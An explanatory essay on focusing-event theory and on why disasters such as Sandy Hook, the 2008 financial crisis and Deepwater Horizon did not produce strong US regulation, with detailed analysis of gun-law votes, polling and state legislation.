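# Salient disasters that failed to produce decisive regulation

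## How disasters are expected to change the law

Many safety laws follow disasters. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska, and the next year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, ending fourteen years of deadlock over oil-spill legislation. Mass shootings, the 2008 financial crisis, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX and a pair of data scandals were no less vivid, but in the United States they led to hearings and draft bills rather than strong, lasting rules. Political scientists have studied the link between public crises and policy since at least the 1970s. Their work also bears on the newer question of whether a serious accident with artificial intelligence would lead to the binding federal rules that argument alone has not produced.

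### From event to law

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful, widely noticed event that draws public and official attention to a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Officials always have more problems than they can attend to, and statistics alone often fail to make them prioritize one. Kingdon wrote that problems need "a little push" (quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *During Disaster*).

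*After Disaster* (Birkland 1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, made the idea of a focusing event easier to test by setting criteria for it. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must harm an identifiable place or group, or reveal that such harm is possible, and policymakers and the public must learn of it at almost the same time. An event that meets these criteria is still only a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will attract.

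The process starts with attention. Kingdon described policymaking as three mostly separate streams. In the problem stream, issues compete for attention. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the national mood. The streams meet in a policy window, a short period when attention, a ready proposal and favorable political conditions coincide and a law can pass.

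The standard account is roughly that a disaster draws everyone's attention to a problem at once. Groups that already cared about the problem mobilise, and people who already have a proposal present it as the answer. If the government is willing, it passes the proposal before attention moves on. Having a proposal ready matters because, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out, attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work through the options from scratch.

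Anthony Downs's well-known 1972 article, "Up and Down with Ecology", explains in five stages why public attention moves on. At first a problem exists but few people notice it. The public then discovers it with alarm and becomes enthusiastic about solving it. Next, people realise what significant progress would cost, their interest gradually declines, and the problem passes into a "post-problem" stage. On this view, support fades partly because people get bored and partly because a vague demand for action has turned into a specific bill with specific losers.

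Peters and Hogwood tested the cycle in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) and found that organisational activity in government peaks during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. A statute can take many months, however, and the detailed rules under it can take years. There is also some evidence that public attention now fades sooner. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) compared Google searches for 18 hurricanes (six before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after) and found significantly less interest in the later storms. The samples are small and hurricanes differ greatly in the damage they do, so this is suggestive at most.

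The theory is more pessimistic than the popular idea that a bad enough disaster will force a law through. Cairney and Zahariadis write that most windows close before anyone can exploit them. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026) reviews later research on what makes the difference, including whether the public already cared about the subject, whether the cause of the harm is clear, and whether organised groups stand ready. Birkland contrasts the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which did highly visible damage, with the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which had intangible effects, came amid an already polarised debate, and led to less concrete results.

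More attention may even make agreement harder on some subjects. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings, which dominate the agenda but seldom change policy because each side fills the debate with its own version of the problem and its own solution. Kingdon's framework, a theory of policymaking under ambiguity, predicts this kind of contest. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe ambiguity as having more than one way of thinking about the same problem.

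Later researchers split Kingdon's policy window in two. In the agenda window, a problem and an idea come together as a proposal. In the decision window, politicians decide whether to adopt it, and Signé notes that veto power and party numbers matter at this stage. A disaster can open the agenda window without leading politicians to adopt the proposal.

### The path through Congress, the agencies and the courts

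American lawmaking has many veto points, stages at which one actor or a minority can stop a proposal. A federal bill reaches its first in committee, where the chair decides whether to hold a hearing or a vote. Most bills get no further, without anyone having to vote against them. In the House of Representatives, the majority party's leaders then decide whether the bill comes to the floor, where a simple majority can pass it. A majority of members can force a vote by signing a discharge petition, but members of the leaders' own party who sign must defy them in public.

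Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where debate can continue until senators vote to end it. That vote, called cloture, normally needs 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can block a bill that the other 59 support. They may get two chances, because a bill can need one cloture vote before debate begins and another before final passage. Budget bills can avoid this requirement through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority. But senators can strike out provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, which excludes most safety regulation.

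Both chambers must then agree on identical text. The president can sign the bill or veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

After a regulatory statute is signed, an agency often has to turn its goal into detailed binding rules, with drafts and public comment along the way. This process, called rulemaking, usually gets far less press coverage than the statute did, but the companies that must comply still have strong reasons to send lawyers and long technical comments. Dilution is the weakening of a statute through exemptions, definitions and delays introduced during rulemaking or afterward. Congress can also deny the agency money to enforce a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, it can cancel a recent rule with simple majorities and the president's signature, which takes fewer senators than are normally needed to pass the statute behind the rule.

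A company harmed by a rule can then usually challenge it in court, where judges can strike down the statute as unconstitutional or the rule as going beyond the statute. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Even if a rule survives, the next administration can repeat the rulemaking process and reach a different result.

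Opponents can stop a bill by winning at any one stage. Suppose a bill faces seven veto points and has an 80 percent chance of getting past each, independently. Its chance of getting past all seven is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21 percent. In practice the stages are not independent. A disaster can raise the odds at several of them together, which is why it can break a deadlock, but it does this mainly for the stages that fall soon after the event. Congress enacted the Volcker Rule, a limit on banks' trading for their own profit, in July 2010, less than two years after the worst of the financial crisis, but regulators did not finish the detailed version until December 2013.

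### Four ways of falling short

Decisive regulation means binding, enforceable rules that address the cause of the harm and survive implementation and changes of government. Voluntary pledges and one-off fines do not meet this standard.

A disaster can also lead to a large law that addresses something other than what went wrong. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security and moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency into it. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), argues that little about the attacks had pointed to major faults in emergency management, and that the new emphasis on terrorism left the country less able to handle natural disasters. DeLeo and colleagues make the more general point that a new law does not prove that anyone learned from the event. Many such laws only send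 more money to existing programmes.

A response can fall short of decisive regulation in four ways. Legislators may pass no law. They may pass one that loosens the rules the event had called into question. A law may pass but lose much of its force in implementation. Or a later government may undo a law or rule that has taken effect.

| Event | Harm | Main proposal | Outcome | Way of falling short |
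|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandy Hook school shooting, 2012 | 26 deaths at the school | Background checks on more gun sales | 54 senators voted in favour; it needed 60 | No law |
| Mass shootings in Republican-controlled states | Deaths in many separate attacks | Tighter state gun laws | Legislatures loosened gun laws | Law in the opposite direction |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Millions of lost jobs and homes | Limits on banks' trading for their own profit (the Volcker Rule) | Law in 2010; regulators wrote in exemptions and later loosened the rule | Diluted in implementation |
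| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 deaths; largest marine oil spill in US history | New drilling-safety law | No such law; an agency rule of 2016, which the next administration loosened in 2019 | No law; rule partly undone |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | 346 deaths | Less approval of aircraft by the manufacturer's own staff | A 2020 law tightened oversight and kept the practice | Diluted |
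| Equifax breach, 2017; Cambridge Analytica scandal, 2018 | Exposure of data on about 147 million people; misuse of data on up to 87 million | General federal privacy law | No such law | No law |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The 737 MAX law fits its label only loosely, since part of the weakness was in the original statute. The Volcker Rule still exists, and whether it counts as a failure depends on how much weakening is acceptable. Hardly any rule lasts through two or three changes of government unchanged, so whether a rule "survives" is a matter of degree.

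### How often disasters change policy

Famous cases are weak evidence of what usually happens after a disaster. Finding that out requires studying many events or countries. The broadest evidence of this kind concerns natural hazards, where there is often no company to regulate.

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, studied 85 countries that had reported their progress under a United Nations framework for reducing disaster risk. Each country scored itself from 1 to 5 on 22 activities. The researchers compared the change in each country's average score between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the hazards it had suffered in 2007–2011, relative to its own long-run average. If disasters drive reform, countries that had an unusually bad 2007–2011 should have improved more.

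About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement in policy, but those hit harder by disasters did not improve more. The correlation was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, whether disasters were measured by number of events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. Neither national income nor the countries' starting scores explained this result.

This applies only partly to American regulation. The scores are self-reported and measure preparedness under a voluntary framework, not binding rules on an industry. Japan's score, for example, did not change after the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident, even though Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012. Many of the hazards were also fairly small. In Australia, 21 deaths in floods and storms were enough for a period to count as unusually deadly. Averages over several years can hide a single memorable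 disaster. The study is therefore weak evidence about rare national shocks, but better evidence against the idea that policy responds in proportion to harm.

In *Do natural hazard events and disasters trigger political and legislative change?*, Kirk, Ricart and colleagues (2025) reviewed 99 papers from 2011 to 2021 on natural hazards that had hit farming, forestry or fishing, mostly in industralised countries; 36 concerned the United States. They found limited evidence of political or legislative change. Two exceptions stood out: Australia's Millennium Drought, which led to a national Water Act in 2007, and the British floods of 2007, which led to a flood-management act in 2010. More typically, the authorities held a review. After a one-in-a-hundred-year flood in a farming region of New Zealand, for example, they reviewed their policies but made no substantial changes. Because researchers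 choose events that interest them, the 99 papers are not a random sample of disasters and cannot show how often disasters lead to such change. The findings do, however, broadly agree with those of the study of 85 countries.

### The trouble with studying failures

The table includes only disasters that did not lead to decisive regulation, so it cannot by itself show what causes failure. Even if intense industry lobbying followed every one of them, lobbying would not explain the failures if it were just as common before strong laws. Oil companies also lobbied over the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which was a strong law. The same problem applies to fading attention and to the number of veto points, which was the same in 1990 as it is now.

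It helps to compare events that were alike in most respects but had different outcomes. Nohrstedt and colleagues propose pairs of countries to compare. Chile and Japan are both rich, and both suffered economic losses far above their own averages, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest gain of all, while Japan's did not change. Unusually heavy losses therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and a researcher has to look at what happened inside each government. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?* applies a similar logic within one country, asking which floods in two centuries of Swiss history changed policy and which did not. The American equivalent is to compare disasters that failed to produce strong statutes with those that did.

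A single case can still show why a particular vote failed. When 54 senators vote for a measure that needs 60, it is clear without a comparison that the threshold stopped it that day. It is harder to know whether the measure would have become law under a lower threshold, since the House had yet to vote.

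## Sandy Hook and the background-check bill that majorities supported

On December 14, 2012, a gunman murdered twenty children and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Few events fit the definition of a focusing event better. President Barack Obama received a task force's recommendations within a month, and Harry Reid, the Democratic leader of the Senate, soon had a gun bill that would extend background checks. The proposal was an old one, and Democrats held the Senate and the presidency, though not the House.

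### What the amendment would have required

Federal law already required licensed gun dealers, but not private sellers, to check whether a buyer was barred from owning a gun. Reid's bill would have required checks on almost all transfers, as PolitiFact explains. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Pat Toomey, a Republican from Pennsylvania, wrote a milder replacement to win over colleagues who disliked that requirement.

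The Manchin–Toomey amendment would have required background checks for two kinds of private sale, according to a summary by the Pennsylvania gun-control group CeaseFirePA (2013). These were sales at or just outside a gun show, defined as any event with more than 75 guns for sale, and sales that followed an online or print advertisement. Other sales and gifts between friends or relatives would have needed no check. For covered sales, the seller would have had to go through a licensed dealer, who would run the check and keep the same records as for any other sale. The FBI would still have had to destroy its evidence of a passed check within 24 hours, and the existing ban on a federal gun registry would have stayed.

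The National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest gun-rights group, claimed in its *Statement from Chris W. Cox on U.S. Senate Defeat of Manchin-Toomey-Schumer Amendment* (2013) that the proposal would have required lifelong friends, neighbours and some family members to get the federal government's permission to exchange guns. But the amendment exempted family members, as PolitiFact pointed out, and it covered friends and neighbours only if the sale came about through a gun show or an advertisement.

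A better argument against the amendment was that checks on private sales would not have stopped the Sandy Hook gunman, who used weapons his mother had bought legally. The amendment's supporters were using a policy window to pass something they had wanted for years. Even if it reduced everyday gun crime, it would have only partly met the standard of decisive regulation, because it did not address the cause of this massacre.

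### The vote of April 2013

On April 17, 2013, the Senate voted 54 to 46 for the amendment, short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a threatened filibuster. Four Republicans voted for it (Toomey, Susan Collins of Maine, John McCain of Arizona and Mark Kirk of Illinois). The Hill's *Senate rejects background checks on gun purchases in 54-46 vote* lists five Democrats who voted against it: Mark Pryor of Arkansas, Max Baucus of Montana, Heidi Heitkamp of North Dakota, Mark Begich of Alaska, and Reid. Reid supported the amendment but switched his vote at the last minute so that he could bring it up again. Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013) noted that the amendment therefore had 55 supporters.

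Even if all five Democrats who voted no had voted yes, the amendment would have had 59 votes and needed at least one more Republican. According to the party breakdown published by ProPublica, 41 of the 45 Republicans voted no. Any explanation of the defeat has to account for those 41 as well as the four Democrats who voted no because they opposed the amendment.

Manchin and Toomey offered the same proposal again in December 2015, after a new run of shootings. The Durango Herald reported that the NRA had emailed its members asking them to contact their senators, and the amendment failed again.

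### What the polls showed

National polls before the vote found around 90 percent support for wider background checks. Support slipped slightly over the spring but stayed very high. For *Broad Support for Renewed Background Checks Bill, Skepticism about Its Chances* (2013), the Pew Research Center interviewed 1,504 adults two weeks after the vote. Pew asked whether they favoured checks on private and gun-show sales, and separately whether Congress should pass the Senate bill if someone reintroduced it.

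| Group | Favour the checks | Want the bill passed |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 81% | 73% |
| Democrats | 83% | 88% |
| Independents | 80% | 71% |
| Republicans | 81% | 57% |
| Conservative Republicans | 77% | 50% |
| Republicans and leaners who agreed with the Tea Party | 63% | 28% |

Republicans and Democrats supported background checks at almost the same rate, but they were 31 points apart on the bill. Supporters of checks who opposed the bill told Pew that it was flawed or contained more than background checks, threatened individual rights, or would give the government too much power. A Republican senator looking at these numbers would have seen that the idea was popular but that the bill split the party's own voters, and that the most conservative of them, who tend to turn out in primaries, opposed it.

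Pew also asked which mattered more, controlling gun ownership or protecting gun rights. Days after the shooting, 49 percent chose control and 42 percent chose rights. By May the split was 50 to 48. Support for gun control had barely changed, but support for gun rights had risen six points, cutting the lead that Sandy Hook had produced from seven points to two.

### How an intense minority wins

A senator who wants to be re-elected has to consider how many votes a position will change, which can differ from how many people agree with it. Most voters choose candidates for other reasons, such as the economy or party loyalty. An intense minority is a small group whose members decide their vote on one issue, opposed by a larger group that cares less about it.

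Let *s* be the share of voters who support a bill. Among the supporters, a fraction *p* will vote on this issue alone, and among the opponents a fraction *q* will. A senator who backs the bill gains *sp* of the electorate and loses (1 − *s*)*q*. Backing the bill therefore loses votes whenever

(1 − *s*)*q* > *sp*

Suppose that 85 percent of voters support the bill, and that 2 percent of supporters and 15 percent of opponents are single-issue voters. A senator who backs the bill gains 0.85 × 0.02, or 1.7 percent of the electorate, and loses 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25 percent. In a state with a million voters, the senator sides with 850,000 of them and loses a net 5,500 votes.

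The condition is hard to meet when support is high, though. At 85 percent support, opponents must be almost six times as likely as supporters to vote on the issue alone, compared with one and a half times as likely at 60 percent.

Opponents of gun control were more single-minded than supporters, but by far less than a factor of six. Gallup's *Quarter of U.S. Voters Say Candidate Must Share View on Guns* reported that in October 2015, 40 percent of voters who wanted looser gun laws would vote only for a candidate who agreed with them, compared with 21 percent of those who wanted stricter laws. Taken literally, these figures imply that backing a gun-control bill wins votes wherever more than about 66 percent of voters support it, so the background-check bill should have been an easy vote almost everywhere.

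There are at least two ways to resolve this difficulty. People probably exaggerate how much a single issue decides their vote. A quarter of Gallup's respondents said that guns decided theirs, yet fewer than 2 percent name gun control in Gallup's polls on the most important problem facing the country. The true values of *p* and *q* may be far smaller than the polled ones, and their ratio may be different.

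Single-issue voters may instead judge a senator by which side the senator seems to be on, rather than by a particular bill. Then the relevant *s* is closer to Pew's 50 percent for gun control than to its 81 percent for background checks. In the same survey, 31 percent of people who put gun control first said they would not vote for a candidate who disagreed with them on guns, compared with 41 percent of those who put gun rights first. That gives 15.5 percent gained against 19.7 percent lost. This crude calculation shows how a senator could lose votes by backing something that four in five people favour.

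The gap in intensity may have closed since then. In PRRI's *Who Thinks Their Freedoms to Buy or Own a Gun Are Restricted*, published before the 2024 election, 41 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats said they would vote only for candidates who shared their views on gun laws. Party is an imperfect stand-in for opinion on guns, but if the two sides now care equally, the intensity argument is weaker today than in 2013.

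### Evidence from senators' votes

If fear of single-issue voters changes how senators act, the effect should be largest when an election is near. Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*, using Senate votes on gun regulation from 1994 to 2012. Senators serve six-year terms and a third of the seats come up every two years, so some senators are always closer to an election than others. The researchers compared senators with one another and with their own records in other years.

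Democratic senators were 7 to 8.5 percentage points more likely to vote the pro-gun way in the last two years of their terms, and about 10 points more likely when compared with their own earlier votes. Republicans' voting did not change. The paper gives the example of Tom Harkin of Iowa, who took the pro-gun side in one of 11 gun votes. That vote, in 2008, was the only one of the 11 that fell just before he faced re-election.

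The study's best feature is that it repeats the test on issues where its theory predicts different results. On the environment, the intense minority is pro-environment, and Republicans were the ones who shifted, by only about two points. On abortion, both sides have committed single-issue voters, and neither party's senators shifted. Democrats who were retiring or held very safe seats also did not make the pro-gun shift. It appeared only in states with a moderate number of gun enthusiasts, measured by subscriptions to gun magazines. Democrats can ignore gun enthusiasts where they are few and always vote with them where they are numerous.

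Three of the four estimates that compare different senators are significant only at the 10 percent level, and retiring and safe-seat Democrats cast so few votes that the absence of an effect among them is weak evidence. Still, the overall pattern would be hard to explain if single-issue voters had no influence.

The theory fits the Democratic defectors of 2013 fairly well. Pryor and Begich both faced re-election in conservative states the following year. Heitkamp had just begun a six-year term, so an upcoming election cannot explain her vote, but the theory predicts that a Democrat from a state like North Dakota will be pro-gun throughout the term. Baucus fits less well, because he announced within a week of the vote that he planned to retire.

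The study explains much less about the 41 Republicans. It assumes that Republican senators are pro-gun by conviction, and finds that their votes do not change as elections approach. Either conviction or a constant fear of primary voters could explain that pattern equally well, and the data cannot distinguish between them.

Political scientist Seth Hill generalizes the argument in *Frustrated Majorities* (2022). He assumes that candidates know what voters want but are unsure how much they care. Voters show that they care by doing things that take time or money, such as writing to a senator or donating to a campaign. Candidates can be surer of winning the votes of people who do this, so they sometimes side with an intense minority over a majority that cares less. In a chapter on Sandy Hook, Hill concludes that opponents of new gun laws appear to have used such actions in this way.

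Pew's survey partly supports the idea that gun-rights supporters were more politically active. About 12 percent of people who prioritized gun rights had given money to a group active on gun policy in the previous six months, compared with 3 percent of those who prioritized gun control. But the two sides had contacted public officials at nearly the same rate, 11 percent against 9. The background-check bill failed even though Sandy Hook had made gun-control supporters almost as vocal as their opponents.

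Goidel, Davis and Gåddie (2023), who reviewed the book, doubt that politicians know what voters want, since research finds that politicians often misjudge it. They also ask whether anyone can measure intensity well enough to predict when a majority will lose, rather than explain it afterwards. Hill replies that majorities can lose in the model even when candidates know everything, but only when the minority is large enough and cares enough. The second objection seems to me more serious, because without measured values of *p* and *q*, almost any defeat of a popular bill can be attributed to an intense minority.

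### Organisation, money and the Senate's small states

Gun-rights groups were also far richer and better organised than their opponents. KPBS (2013) reported that in early 2013 the NRA had annual revenue of more than $200 million, while the Brady Campaign and its sister organisation, perhaps the leading gun-control groups, had about $6 million. The political scientist Kristin Goss told The Trace, a news site that covers guns, that pro-gun organisations had a well-developed infrastructure and long experience of mobilising people.

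The best evidence on money concerns the House. In *Financial Firepower*, Baldwin, Iwasaki and Donohue (2025) matched 503 fatal school shootings between 2000 and 2024 with monthly spending by pro-gun political action committees (PACs), which raise money to support candidates. After a fatal school shooting, these PACs spent about 30 percent more on candidates in the affected district. The increase was concentrated in districts decided by five points or less, and other mass shootings had no significant effect. Gun-safety PACs also raised their spending, by about 20 percent, according to Stanford Law School's *After Fatal School Shootings, Campaign Cash Surges—and Congress Stays Stuck*, which summarises the published version of the study. They began to respond as quickly as pro-gun PACs only after the Parkland school shooting of 2018, so in 2013 they did little to offset pro-gun spending.

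This shows that gun groups treat a shooting as a political threat, but not that their money changes votes, since the study measures spending and PACs tend to support candidates who already agree with them. Bouton and colleagues also point out that the sums are relatively small, with spending on gun lobbying at about 2 percent of what the finance and insurance industry spends. They think the NRA's power comes from telling committed voters how their senators have voted. If so, the effects of organisation and voter intensity are hard to separate, because the organisation gives that intensity its political influence.

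Every state has two senators, which gives extra weight to thinly populated rural states that tend to be conservative. The amendment still won a majority, so this extra weight mattered mainly by making the last five of the 60 votes harder to find. The four Democrats who opposed the amendment on its merits came from Alaska, Arkansas, Montana and North Dakota, none of which has much more than three million people. But Manchin of West Virginia and Collins of Maine, who voted yes, also represented small states, and both senators from Texas, the second most populous state, voted no.

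Voter intensity has the best direct evidence of the three explanations, but that evidence is about Democrats. A simpler explanation may be enough for most of the Republicans. Their constituents were much less keen on the bill than the country as a whole, and they could lose a primary by supporting it.

### Whether polls overstate support

The majority found in polls may not have been real. Voters in several states have since voted directly on background checks, and support was much lower than polls had suggested. The Trace (2022) describes an analysis by Nate Cohn of *The New York Times*, who compared the results of four ballot measures with the support that national surveys implied. In Washington State in 2014, 59 percent voted for wider checks, 22 points below expectation. In Nevada in 2016, 50 percent did, 36 points below expectation. Support also fell well short in Maine and in California,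 where the measure concerned ammunition. In each state, the result closely resembled the 2016 presidential vote.

Cohn's comparison does not prove that the polls were wrong about what people think. Bouton and colleagues note that single-issue voters are more likely to turn out for a ballot measure, and that its wording can sway people. A campaign also gives opponents months to attack the details. But a senator up for re-election faces the same turnout and the same attacks, so the ballot results are probably the better guide to the political cost of a vote.

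At 50 percent support, the condition (1 − *s*)*q* > *sp* reduces to *q* > *p*, so backing the bill loses votes if opponents are even slightly more single-minded than supporters. With Gallup's 2015 figures, it would have lost votes in both Nevada and Washington. The usual story, in which a tenth of the country defeats the other nine-tenths, then arises mostly because polls ask people about a policy before anyone has campaigned against it.

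Some evidence suggests that voters would punish senators who opposed the bill. *92%: Not the Only Number You Should Know in the Gun Debate* (Trumble and Erickson, 2013) reports a poll in which 51 percent of voters said they would be less likely to support such a senator, and only 14 percent more likely. But their organisation, Third Way, campaigned for the bill, and what people say they will do in an election is a poor guide to what they do. Research that Baldwin and colleagues cite found that school shootings had no measurable effect on turnout, voter registration or how incumbents fared in later elections.

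### The 2022 Act

Congress did eventually pass a gun law after two mass shootings in May 2022, when gunmen killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. President Biden signed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act on June 25, after it passed the Senate with 65 votes, 15 of them from Republicans.

The Act tightened background checks on buyers under 21 and barred more people with a record of domestic violence from having guns, closing what campaigners called the "boyfriend loophole". It paid for mental health care and school safety, and gave money to states with "red flag" laws, which let a judge take guns from someone who seems dangerous. It also widened the definition of a gun dealer, so more sellers must run checks.

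McDermott and Jones (2022), in *Because It Can Explain the Conditions Needed to Pass Bipartisan Gun Legislation*, offer several reasons why the 2022 gun law passed. Public attention grew in the weeks after Uvalde instead of fading, partly because John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, had opened talks with the Democrat Chris Murphy within days. Cornyn showed Republican colleagues polls in which gun owners supported the provisions. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, wanted to win back suburban voters before the midterm elections. Democrats had struggled to pass much else, and this time preferred a modest law to a vote that would embarrass their opponents.

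The election calendar also helped. Only two of the 15 Republicans were running for re-election that year. One of them, Todd Young of Indiana, had already won his primary, and the other, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, did not face a closed one. Four more were retiring, and the remaining nine were not up for election. This pattern is consistent with primary voters, and not only conviction, having held Republicans back. However, 15 senators are a small sample, and McDermott and Jones chose their reasons after the fact.

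The negotiators got past the filibuster by settling for a much smaller law, limited to measures that the intense minority did not much mind. It left out universal background checks, which 89 percent of the public supported in a poll that June, and even the narrower checks in Manchin–Toomey. It also left out a three-day waiting period and a minimum age of 21 for buying any gun, each of which had around 80 percent support.

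By 2026 the Act was still law, but the Trump administration was cutting back what agencies did under it. The NRA's lobbying arm welcomed the cancellation of millions of dollars in violence-prevention grants, most of them set up under the Act (NRA-ILA, *Trump Administration Cuts Off Funding Spigot to More Gun Control Groups*, 2025). In April 2026 the Justice Department proposed repealing a 2024 rule that had used the new definition of a dealer to require thousands more sellers, at gun shows and elsewhere, to run background checks (PBS News, *Blanche, newly confirmed ATF head Cekada propose gun regulation rollbacks*, 2026). That rule was the closest the federal government had come to the 2013 Manchin-Toomey proposal. The stricter checks on buyers under 21 are in the statute, so no agency can repeal them. A House bill, the *Second Amendment Restoration Act of 2025*, would repeal all of the Act's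 firearm provisions.

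## Mass shootings followed by looser gun laws in Republican-controlled states

In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting in the state. On average, states did not tighten their gun laws after such shootings, even though most can pass a gun law with simple majorities and the governor's signature. This suggests that the Senate's 60-vote threshold, which stopped Manchin–Toomey, was not the main obstacle to tighter laws.

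### Twenty-five years of state gun laws

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) examines more than 20,000 gun bills that state legislators introduced between 1990 and 2014, and the 3,199 gun laws that states enacted. Coders read a summary of each law and judged whether it tightened gun control, loosened it or did neither. For example, lowering the age for buying a handgun from 21 to 18 would count as loosening, and making it a felony to fire a gun near a school would count as tightening. The researchers counted a mass shooting only if it killed at least three people who were not relatives or partners of the gunman.

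The study compares a state's gun legislation in the year after a shooting with that state's usual level, then adjusts for any change that year in states without a shooting. Simply comparing states with and without shootings would mislead, because big states tend to have more shootings and more bills. The method isolates the effect of a shooting only if its timing is unrelated to whatever else drives gun legislation, which seems a fair assumption. Of 32 variables the researchers checked, only unemployment predicted shootings, and legislators introduce fewer gun bills when unemployment is high, so unemployment would tend to hide an effect.

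After a mass shooting, legislators introduced 15 percent more gun bills, or about two and a half extra in an average state. The researchers estimate that it would take about 125 ordinary gun homicides to prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting, though they call the figure imprecise. Each hour of national evening news about guns in the ten days after a shooting was associated with a further 13 percent increase in bills. Mass shootings therefore put guns on the legislative agenda, but the laws that resulted depended on the party in control.

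| Outcome in the year after a shooting | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced, all states | +15% | +1% to +32% |
| Loosening laws, Republican legislature | +123% | +34% to +270% |
| Tightening laws, Republican legislature | 0% | −37% to +59% |
| Loosening laws, Democratic legislature | −22% | −63% to +68% |
| Tightening laws, Democratic legislature | +1% | −24% to +33% |

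The percentages and intervals follow from the study's published coefficients and standard errors. (Its text gives the Republican increase in loosening laws as 115 percent, slightly less than the coefficient implies.)

The increase in laws loosening gun rules after mass shootings in Republican-controlled states is very unlikely to be chance. In 1,000 simulations that assigned imaginary shootings to states at random, fewer than one in a hundred gave a result as strong, and dropping any single state made little difference. The size of the increase is much less certain, and could be anywhere from a third to more than threefold. It is also small in absolute terms, because an average state passed only about one loosening law every four years. A doubling would therefore mean about one extra law for every four shootings.

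The finding of no significant effect in Democratic-controlled states doesn't rule out a one-third increase in tightening laws, which would be a substantial response. The coders disagreed about nearly half of all the laws, leaving 312 that they agreed were loosening, and the study counts a trivial law the same as a sweeping one. Because it compares states with one another, it would miss the effect of a shooting like Sandy Hook if that shooting influenced every legislature at once.

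The main finding has an exception, given in a footnote. After shootings that killed ten or more people, states controlled by either party passed more laws tightening gun control. This result rests on only 11 cases (each is one state in one year), but it suggests that the deadliest shootings may affect legislation differently from the rest.

### Too many guns or too few

Supporters and opponents of gun control blame mass shootings on opposite problems. Supporters say dangerous people can get powerful weapons too easily. A week after Sandy Hook, Wayne LaPierre, then head of the NRA, argued that only "a good guy with a gun" could stop a bad one, implying that there are too few armed defenders. Both explanations fit a gunman who bought a rifle easily and met nobody able to shoot back, so each party can treat the massacre as a reason to pass the laws it already wanted.

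Luca and colleagues give two examples from just after their data end. Florida passed a law in 2019 allowing teachers to carry guns in schools, the year after a gunman killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland. Supporters of the law said that armed staff could shoot back. Texas expanded its school marshal programme, which trains teachers to carry weapons, after a gunman killed ten people at Santa Fe High School in 2018. Both measures were serious attempts to stop school shootings, whatever their merits, but neither restricts who can get a gun.

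This explains why the parties respond in different directions, but not why only the Republican response shows up clearly. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings* reports the researchers' suggestion that Republicans "owned" the gun issue in this period. Their voters cared more about it and were better organised, the same imbalance that helped defeat the background-check bill in Congress. If pressure from gun owners fully explained the effect, it should be larger in states with more of them. Luca and colleagues tested this, using the share of suicides that involve a gun as a stand-in for ownership, and found no such pattern. The legislators may have passed these laws because they believed in them.

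### Whether shootings change voters' minds

Another possibility is that shootings make Republican voters keener on gun rights and their legislators follow. Political scientists have disagreed for years about whether shootings change opinion at all.

In *Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control*, Newman and Hartman (2017) found that among about 55,000 people surveyed in 2010, those who lived nearer to a past mass shooting supported gun control somewhat more, whichever party they favoured. Places that have had shootings may differ in other ways, so the researchers also looked at people who had answered the survey twice. Those who had a shooting nearby between interviews had moved toward gun control.

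David Barney and Brian Schaffner reanalysed the repeat interviews and found that living near a mass shooting had no average effect on support for gun control. Democrats living within 25 miles of a shooting became more supportive, and Republicans less. Tufts Now's *Why Mass Shootings Don't Lead to Gun Control* (2019) presented this as public opinion polarising after each mass shooting, a broader claim than a study of nearby residents can support.

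In their reply, *Accounting for Pre-Treatment Exposure in Panel Data*, Newman and Hartman (2019) conceded that they had mistakenly included some shootings that happened after people's interviews. But they pointed out that 70 percent of the people Barney and Schaffner treated as exposed had already lived within 100 miles of another shooting during the previous ten years, and might have changed their minds then. When they excluded people exposed in the previous five years, the effect reappeared, with the odds of supporting stricter laws 27 to 41 percent higher depending on the model. Excluding exposures over ten years should be an even cleaner test, but in one of their models it cut the effect to 5 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. The smaller number of people left in that comparison may explain the drop, but the result is fragile because it depends on the choice of window.

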